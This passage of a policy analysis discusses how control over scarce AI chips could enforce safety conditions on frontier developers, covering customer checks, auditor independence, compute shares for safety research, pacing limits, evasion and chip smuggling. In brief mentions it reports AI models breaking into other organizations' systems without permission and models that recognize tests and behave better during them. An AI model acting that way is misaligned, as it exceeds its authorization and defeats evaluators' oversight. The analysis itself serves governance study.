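The November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including direct and indirect owners, according to the text Johnson quotes. The license requirement depends on what the seller knows, but export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, programs that choose which posts or products people see. A provider that relied on the exception would presumably have to know what its customer was running, so workload classification is already a practical problem. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

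Congress has worked on the same gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote use of controlled chips under export law, but the bill does not seem to have become law. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act in June, which would let providers report to the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. This would help providers that already want to report misuse, but it would not require others to look for it.

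**No federal know-your-customer (KYC) rule in force requires cloud providers to check American developers that rent accelerators in the United States.** In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and have the ability to shut the job down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

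| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | American developer renting at home |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's January 2024 proposal | Apparently never finished | Provider records its details but doesn't verify them or report its training |
| Executive Order 14110's reporting duty | Revoked in January 2025 | Covered, but the developer reports on itself |
| January 2026 rule on H200 exports | In force | Not covered |
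| November 2026 rule on remote access | In force | Not covered |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Covered through the provider |

### What developers had to report under Executive Order 14110

Biden's order used the DPA to make American developers report to Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A developer had to disclose:

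- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them; and
- how the model did in tests for dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

The order also required anyone who had or was acquiring a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, to report its location and computing power. The developer with 30,000 H100s would have had to report its model, but its provider would not have had to report the cluster.

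The order's interim test for foreign cloud customers required both a run above 10^26 operations and a cluster above 10^20 operations a second. A foreign developer could therefore have trained the same model on the same 30,000 chips without anyone reporting it. A safety scheme should not copy that test, because a developer can make up for a smaller cluster by training for longer.

The duty was only to disclose, so a company whose tests went badly still complied by reporting the results. But a provider could have used the reports as easy proof by asking a company for Commerce's receipt before releasing the chips.

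Commerce began collecting information in early 2024. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them. Some opponents disputed whether the DPA allowed this. Others objected that the government would be collecting the industry's most valuable trade secrets, or that an operations count is a poor guide to what a model can do. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation, and Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the quarterly reporting rule. The reporting had lasted about a year, and the government published too little about it for outsiders to judge whether it made any model safer.

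### What bank checks cost and achieve

When Commerce announced its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security compared it to KYC duties in other industries. Banks have the longest experience with these duties. American banks have had to run customer identification programs since 2003 and identify the owners of corporate customers since 2018, using the same 25 percent ownership threshold.

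The cost of customer checks looks bearable. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost the three largest less than 1 percent of their operating expenses and the three smallest about 2 percent. Customer checks made up 29 percent of the compliance cost on average. If cloud checks cost a similar share of operating expenses, the burden would be negligible for Amazon or Google but might be noticeable for a small neocloud.

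Official estimates for the new chip rules are less useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 rule to add 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An applicant could not describe a data center's customer checks and physical security and list its remote users in that time, so the estimate seems to cover little more than filling in the form.

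The evidence on how well bank checks work is discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1 percent of the criminal money that passed through the financial system, though that figure doesn't account for crimes that the checks deterred.

To find out who owns an unfamiliar customer, a cloud provider would rely on paperwork from firms that set up companies for clients. In a field experiment for *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of these firms around the world, asking for a company whose owners would stay hidden. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all, although international standards called for them.

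Banks also file far more reports than investigators pursue. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, a bank trade group, found that investigators followed up on about 4 percent of the reports from the typical bank it surveyed. Reporting too much is safer for a bank because it faces penalties for missing a criminal but not for filing an unnecessary report. Refusing customers can also be safe, and banks have closed the accounts of many honest charities and money-transfer firms because checking them cost more than they brought in. A cloud provider might drop a small AI lab for the same reason.

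Customer checks would be easier in some ways under a compute scheme than in banking. They would cover perhaps a few dozen customers instead of millions, and a provider can look into the staff, investors and reputation of a company that rents 30,000 accelerators. But a bank regulator can tolerate many misses because each is a small part of the total. If the danger comes from a single frontier model, missing one customer could defeat the purpose of the compute scheme.

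### Privacy

Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to store customers' payment details and internet addresses, even for a student renting a cheap server to host a website. Hackers could steal those records, and officials could use them for purposes unrelated to AI. Some commenters in 2021 asked Commerce to stay consistent with European and Californian privacy law. A rule that applied only from 14 million H100-hours would avoid most of these privacy problems, because it would affect only customers with tens of millions of dollars to spend.

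Those customers worry more about secrets than about personal privacy. A competitor that knows the size and start date of a training run can estimate when the next model will come out. A provider needs some of this information anyway to schedule its machines, but it doesn't need the test results, and it could delete its workload records after a fixed period.

The law probably offers developers limited protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect customers' bank records from the government, and a cloud provider's bills and power readings seem fairly similar to those records. Courts give stronger protection to the contents of private messages and might well do the same for a customer's training data. This is another reason to base the checks on metering rather than inspection.

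### When the provider has a stake in the developer

A bank's staff may be tempted not to look closely at a profitable customer. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after prosecutors found that it had limited compliance spending and left most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Cloud providers would face the same temptation, and many have other reasons to favor or harm particular developers.

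Some cloud providers compete with their customers. Google rents accelerators to Anthropic while developing Gemini, and xAI rents out Colossus 1 while developing its own models. A know-your-customer (KYC) check would require Anthropic to disclose its training plans and safety evidence to a competitor, which could then delay access to the chips over a minor paperwork problem. The developer could instead send its evidence to a government office or an independent certifier, which would tell the provider only whether to go ahead. Developers would also need a quick way to appeal delays.

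Some cloud providers own part of the developer they would be checking. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A provider that refused a developer during a shortage could rent the chips to another customer. Renting out 30,000 H100s for 100 days at $3 per GPU-hour would bring in about $216 million. But if the provider owned 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, and the refusal cut the developer's value by 5 percent, the provider would lose $2.5 billion on its shares, more than ten times the rent. It would therefore have a strong incentive to accept a doubtful certificate. For these customers, an outside auditor should do the check, or at least repeat it.

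When a developer trains in its own data center, as Google does with Gemini, there is no customer to check. The rule would have to treat the company's AI division as a customer and have someone outside the company measure its compute use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Heim and other researchers, covers ways to verify compute use without trusting the operator, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Much of that technology still has to be built or tested. Until it is ready, the government could require self-reports like those under Executive Order 14110 and send auditors to compare them with power bills and chip purchases.

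## Safety conditions that an allocator could check

A cloud provider can confirm that a safety certificate is genuine, but somebody must first decide what a developer has to do to earn one. The table lists six possible requirements, roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Condition | What the developer hands over | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | A public document | The allocator, with a checklist |
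| Internal safety team and outside auditor | Staff list, budget, audit contract and finished audit | The auditor, once the allocator has checked its independence |
| Security for model weights | Security plans, access logs and permission to attempt a break-in | Professional security testers |
| Government testing before release | Access to the model, including a version without safeguards | A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute |
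| Minimum share of compute for safety research | Records of every large computing job | An auditor who can read the code |
| Limit on the pace of capability gains | Compute records, training results and test scores | Nobody yet |

### The White House accord

The nearest thing to an agreed American list is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

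1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from breaking into computer systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing; and
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

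The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

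The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive its first audit after its next model is on sale. Each company also appears free to write its own "minimum internal standards", so it could adopt ones it already meets.

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, so a company that misses a deadline risks little beyond embarrassment. An allocator could penalize missed deadlines, for example by refusing priority in 2027 to any developer without an auditor. Nvidia is in a good position to do this because it signed the accord and sells accelerators to several of the other signers. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so Nvidia would also have to require cloud providers to pass the terms on to their customers.

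### Frameworks, teams and auditors

A safety framework typically names the abilities a company considers dangerous, the tests it will run for them and the precautions it will take if a model has them. An allocator could check in an afternoon whether a developer has published one. But California's SB 53 law already makes large frontier developers do so, so requiring a framework would change little at the companies that matter most. A developer can also fill its framework with vague promises, or rewrite it when a promise becomes inconvenient.

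Nobody has shown that safety frameworks prevent accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had one when they disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission. The frameworks may still have helped, since companies without them might have had more incidents or reported fewer. An allocator would learn more by asking whether a company had kept the promises in its framework than by asking whether it had one.

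An internal team could check whether a company meets the safety conditions, but the company can appoint that team without giving it the power to delay a release. The allocator could ask for a record of every time the team requested a delay and how management responded.

An outside auditor should be more independent, but under the accord each company hires its own. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this makes audits much less reliable. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

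An allocator could copy all three changes by choosing the auditor, collecting the fee from the developer and having a second firm repeat part of the work. The benefit might be smaller than in Gujarat, because pollution auditors can measure pollution against a legal limit, while AI auditors have no comparable way to measure whether a model is safe.

### Security and government testing

Thieves who copy a model's weights get the finished model without paying to train it, and they can remove its safeguards. Security testers can check how well the weights are protected by trying to break in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND Corporation, 2024) defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most operations by the most capable states. An allocator could begin with a middle level, because nobody yet knows how to reach the top one reliably. Barnett and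 Scher list strong security for model weights among their open research questions.

A developer could cheat by protecting the data center that the testers visit while its engineers keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The testers should get a list of every place where the company stores weights and choose which ones to test. Of the six conditions, this one probably offers the best combination of a real benefit and a reliable check, and it has a fairly strong legal basis. But it does nothing to prevent harm from a model that stays with its developer.

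Government testing can find such dangers. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how well Anthropic's Mythos could attack a corporate network. But an allocator delivers chips months before the developer finishes training a model on them, so it can't make delivery depend on that model's test results. It could instead require a test of the developer's previous model, and hold back later shipments if the developer released the new model untested.

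A developer could technically comply with a testing requirement by giving testers three days with a version that refuses dangerous requests. The testers would find little, while users with months to experiment might get past the refusals. A rule should set a minimum testing period and require access to a version without safeguards. Models that recognize a test and behave better during it are a harder problem.

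Testing before release may also come too late. A developer can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, so the test should come before heavy internal use. Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on a bad result, so the rule has to state what a developer must fix before going ahead.

### A minimum share of compute for safety research

A developer could meet all the conditions above and still spend almost all its compute on making models more capable. Several researchers have therefore proposed a minimum share for safety. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) suggests 25 percent of compute once models reach a set score on a capability index. ptd took that figure from the share of a nuclear plant's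 capital costs that often goes to safety, which is a weak basis for an AI rule. According to Gan, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026.

Gan built a mathematical model of what a larger share might achieve. In the model, one company moves from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. The danger that people permanently lose control of AI rises as the AI improves, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

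A regulator can move compute into safety research from either of the other two uses, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability advance may be delayed by more than 12 months. In the main result, the regulator takes the compute from customers and uses more of it for safety early in the period.

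The model adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The hazards below follow from Gan's rounded probabilities.

| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Cumulative hazard | Hazard with more safety research | Catastrophe probability with more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 14% |

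In both cases, the extra safety research roughly halves the hazard. The starting probabilities are assumptions. Gan took 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and used 25 percent as a lower alternative.

The halving also depends on an assumption about how fast safety research reduces danger. Gan set this rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. At that rate, about eight months of safety research at the 5 percent share would halve all later danger. Nobody has measured anything like this rate, and Gan describes the results as a "conditional scenario", not as estimates of the real probability.

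Extra safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Tripling the share from 5 to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about 37 percent. Learning early helps more than learning late, because the knowledge reduces danger for longer. If Gan is right about this, an allocator shouldn't phase in a minimum share slowly.

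Gan also asks who should give up the compute. Taking it from customers worsens service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. When research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, customers lose less per unit of danger removed if the cuts come from capability research. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests cutting capability research.

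In Gan's model, the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the split, and the company has no aims of its own. The model therefore leaves out the allocator's main problem, and its results suggest what a minimum share might be worth if somebody could verify it.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A real regulator would have to classify each project, and many projects advance both safety and capabilities. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method. In 2022, OpenAI researchers applied it to a model with 1.3 billion weights, and people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method made models better behaved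 and much more useful, so an auditor could reasonably have classified it as either safety or capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, propose a strict test. They would count work as capability research if it made models more capable at all, even if it also made them safer. They admit that they can't define this crisply. Under their plan:

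1. The company logs every computing job, with its GPU-hours, its owner and the code and data it uses.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capability research and other work.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

The random sample would catch widespread mislabeling. Suppose a tenth of the compute that a company reports as other work is really capability research. If the sample is weighted by compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, 30 projects have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that is mislabeled (1 − 0.9^30). If only a fiftieth is mislabeled, the chance falls to 45 percent. Readers would also have to recognize the mislabeled project from a description the company wrote, and they would never see work run on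 computers the company left out of the log.

Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat their basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the share Gan's company initially devotes to safety. A minimum safety share of 10 percent would then be almost impossible to enforce. The same error would matter much less under a rule that cut capability research from two thirds of compute to a fifth.

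A minimum share also rewards waste. Because GPU-hours measure effort rather than results, a developer could reach the minimum by running the same safety tests thousands of times. Under a cap on capability research, the company gains nothing from such padding, because it could use the remaining compute to serve customers.

### Limits on the pace of progress

Such a cap is one way of "pacing" AI, which means delaying when models reach a given level of ability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project, OpenAI and Anthropic have since put forward ideas, but they disagree about what to measure.

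The AI Futures Project proposes measuring how companies use their chips. Its example shows how far compute might shift, and it counts customer traffic as capability research if the company later trains on it.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
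| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for setting limits based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next fragment of text are. Companies would agree on the limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about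 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming the usual units, GPT-3.5's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the later models' predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.1.

More efficient training methods lower a model's loss, but a count of chips would not reflect this improvement. An employee of METR, an organization that tests AI models, makes this point in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

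Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses the reinforcement learning that comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
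|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved enormously. A limit on loss alone would have done little to slow that progress.

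In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

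Kaplan adds that a company could shift its loss figure by changing its training setup or the format of the test. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so an allocator couldn't compare OpenAI's number with Anthropic's. And a limit on loss might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

Anthropic would instead combine measures of overall ability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, whereas The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in OpenAI's essays. Using several measures makes the condition harder to game but also harder to turn into a rule, because somebody has to decide what happens when the measures disagree.

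Any of these limits would need good records of compute use. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that without them, a developer could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. This seems right for OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures too, since a company could report the loss of one model while training a better one elsewhere. An allocator should probably require the records first and set a limit only after auditors have shown that they can check the records.

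The proposals also aim for different amounts of delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. An American rule on chip deliveries could supply only part of that.

### A workable rule

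An allocator doesn't have to apply every condition at once. Suppose a developer wants priority for 30,000 accelerators a quarter. The numbers here are invented, but a rule could work like this:

1. Entry test: The developer publishes its framework, names its safety team, accepts an auditor chosen by the allocator and lets security testers attack its systems.
2. Provisional access: If it passes, it gets priority for two quarters while the auditor finishes the first report and a government institute tests its latest model.
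3. Graduated cuts: If it breaks a condition, it loses priority for part of its next shipment. The size of the cut depends on the breach.
4. Appeal: A panel independent of the allocator rules on disputes within 14 days.
5. Expiry: The rule ends after 18 months, or sooner if the shortage ends. To renew a condition, the allocator must publish evidence that it has been useful.

Provisional access lets a developer receive chips before testing and auditing are finished. Without it, a developer might wait half a year for its first chips because no auditor was available. The risk is that a careless developer gets 60,000 accelerators before anyone notices it is careless, so the security test should come first.

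The cuts might look like this:

| Breach | Effect on the next 30,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| A report is late | 3,000 lose priority until it arrives |
| The developer leaves a serious weakness unfixed for 90 days | 15,000 lose priority until it fixes the weakness |
| The developer falsifies records or hides a theft of weights | All 30,000 lose priority until it passes a new audit |

Officials are more likely to use the smaller cuts than a complete cutoff, and every cut ends when the developer fixes the problem.

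During an appeal, the seller should set the disputed chips aside or rent them out by the day, so they are still available if the developer wins. Leaving 15,000 accelerators idle for 14 days, at $3 per GPU-hour, would cost about $15 million in lost rent. The side that loses the appeal could pay this cost.

For the first 18 months, developers would report how they divided their compute but would face penalties only for falsifying those reports. This would give auditors time to learn how large their errors are before any developer could lose chips because of its split.

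### Incumbents and political allies

Safety conditions could help the largest developers keep out competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion compute budget but 10 percent of a $200 million one. The six large companies that signed the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If an allocator adopted those standards, these companies would have set the conditions that future competitors must meet to get priority access to compute.

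The current system also disadvantages newcomers, since chip and memory makers favor buyers that pay deposits and commit years ahead. A well-designed rule might improve a small developer's chances by letting it earn priority without paying more. The allocator could pay for audits with a levy on chip purchases, so the biggest buyers would cover most of the cost. It could also exempt developers below a compute threshold, though an exempt company might be able to train a dangerous model as algorithms improve.

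Another safeguard is to reserve some of the supply for newcomers. European rules offer half of the available takeoff and landing slots at crowded airports to new entrants first. But airlines can keep the slots they already use, so few become available at the busiest airports. A reserve of accelerators would have to come out of total production, before long-term contracts are filled, or newcomers would get very little.

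Officials might also use the rule to reward allies. Some evidence for this comes from the tariffs on Chinese goods in Trump's first term, when companies could apply for exemptions. The finance researchers Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas found that companies were more likely to win an exemption if they had given more to Republican politicians, and less likely if they had given more to Democrats. Priority for scarce accelerators could be worth far more than most of those exemptions.

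The government's dispute with Anthropic has already given AI companies reason to worry. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) contrasts the dispute with the White House's commitment to deregulation. An administration with power over chip deliveries could have threatened Anthropic's next training run as well as its government contracts.

Congress could reduce this danger by giving the decisions to a panel whose members serve fixed terms, and by requiring the panel to publish its reasons and every developer's results. Courts could then compare how the panel treated companies with similar records. The panel would need to publish waivers too, since secretly exempting one developer would hurt its rivals as much as penalizing them would.

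Clear conditions also limit favoritism. An official has little room to favor a friend when checking whether testers broke into a data center, but would have much more when deciding whether a project counts as safety research or whether a company is advancing too fast. That is another reason to leave both questions out of the penalties until auditors can measure the answers.

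## Evasion and the strength of the incentive

A developer will probably accept a safety condition if refusing would harm it more than complying. The harm from refusing depends on how much compute the allocator withholds and how much of that the developer can get elsewhere. Most methods of evasion make the withheld compute easier to replace, and a few reduce the burden of compliance by letting the developer fake it.

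### The developer's calculation

Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of research compute, so a developer that halved its research compute would slow to about 71 percent of its former pace. This assumption gives a rough idea of when a developer would refuse a safety condition.

Suppose a project would take 18 months, and the developer's research compute stays constant. If only a fraction *x* of that compute is available, the project takes 18/√*x* months. A safety condition uses a tenth of the compute. If the developer refuses the condition, the allocator withholds 30 percent.

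| Developer's choice | Research compute left | Length of project | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the condition | 90% | 19.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Refuse and replace half of the loss | 85% | 19.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Refuse and replace three quarters | 92.5% | 18.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Refuse and replace nothing | 70% | 21.5 months | 3.5 months |

The developer complies if it can replace only half of the withheld compute, and refuses if it can replace three quarters. It breaks even at two thirds. In general, it complies when

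*c* < *d*(1 − *r*)

where *c* is the share of compute the condition takes, *d* is the share the allocator withholds and *r* is the fraction of the withheld compute that the developer replaces. The square root affects only how much time is at stake. In Gan's own scenario the developer's compute doubles every six months, which shortens the first three delays to about 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 months and leaves their order the same.

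A delay of six weeks could drop a frontier AI developer several places in a ranking of models by ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, so only about four months of progress separated first place from tenth.

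If all its rivals accept the condition, though, a developer doesn't fall behind them by accepting it too. If it refused and replaced three quarters of the loss, it would be about a week ahead of them. It might well give up that week to keep a government contract or reassure its customers.

Some conditions, such as a test that holds up a release, delay the developer directly. In this example, refusing delays a developer by at most 3.5 months, so the threat isn't enough to make a developer accept a condition that delays it by four months.

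The threat is much stronger against a developer that is growing fast. In Gan's scenario, a developer that received no new chips would need almost 32 months to finish the project. If it could get half of the planned growth elsewhere, it would need about 20.5 months. That would remove more than four fifths of the delay, so an allocator has to cut off most other sources of chips before the threat has much effect.

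A developer can also accept the condition and cheat. Suppose it can replace half of any chips it loses, and the allocator withholds the usual 30 percent as soon as it discovers the cheating. The developer loses 1.0 month if it complies honestly and 1.5 months if it is caught cheating, so it loses less time on average by cheating unless the chance of getting caught is above about 64 percent. If it can't replace any chips, a 28 percent chance is enough to deter it. Weak auditing is therefore most harmful when the developer has other sources of compute.

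### Chips a developer already controls

A developer that loses chips can protect its research by serving its customers less. If Gan's company lost 30 of every 100 accelerators, it could keep its research unchanged by cutting the number serving customers from 45 to 15. By Gan's formula, customers would lose about 42 percent of the value of the service.

This would be expensive, but investors might cover the lost revenue for the length of one decisive project. The allocator would then have hurt the developer's customers without slowing its research. A company with few customers has less compute to move from serving them to research, so the threat could work better against a pure research company than against a large company with a popular product.

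Companies that design their own accelerators could use them to avoid a rule that covered only Nvidia's sales. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. They had the computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and nearly seven times that of Colossus 1. Google also rents TPUs to other developers, who could use them to replace some of the computing power Nvidia withheld.

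A developer without a chip design would need years to start evading allocation by making its own chips, and an allocator could prevent most of this evasion by also covering chips that companies make for themselves.

### What chip smuggling shows

The best evidence on evasion comes from a different rule, US restrictions on exporting advanced accelerators to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

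Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each sold. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
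|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates support one another less than they seem to. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took part of its resale method from that work too. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and called the listings' stock figures patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's result also depends heavily on its guess that reporters and investigators notice about a quarter of the smuggling. It based that guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

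Customs records also point to a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. An auditor who relied on honest paperwork would have missed nearly all of this trade. The research group C4ADS (2026) looked for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and could document only 50 that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million.

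Most of the known volume went through a few big intermediaries, and two cases account for about nine tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list. In one case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the rest went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

The other case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks. They also allege that the conspirators showed inspectors thousands of fake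 servers in place of the missing ones. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that one defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty in October, while Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges.

Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* alleges that three people falsely named Thai companies as the buyers. In the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), prosecutors accuse the owner of a California company of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. Some intermediaries are based in the United States. A CBS News investigation found that American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Deccan Chronicle's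 *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Harsh penalties did not prevent any of this. Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for breaking a DPA order. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That premium is a heavy cost for a student or a small company, but a frontier developer facing a year's delay would gladly pay it.

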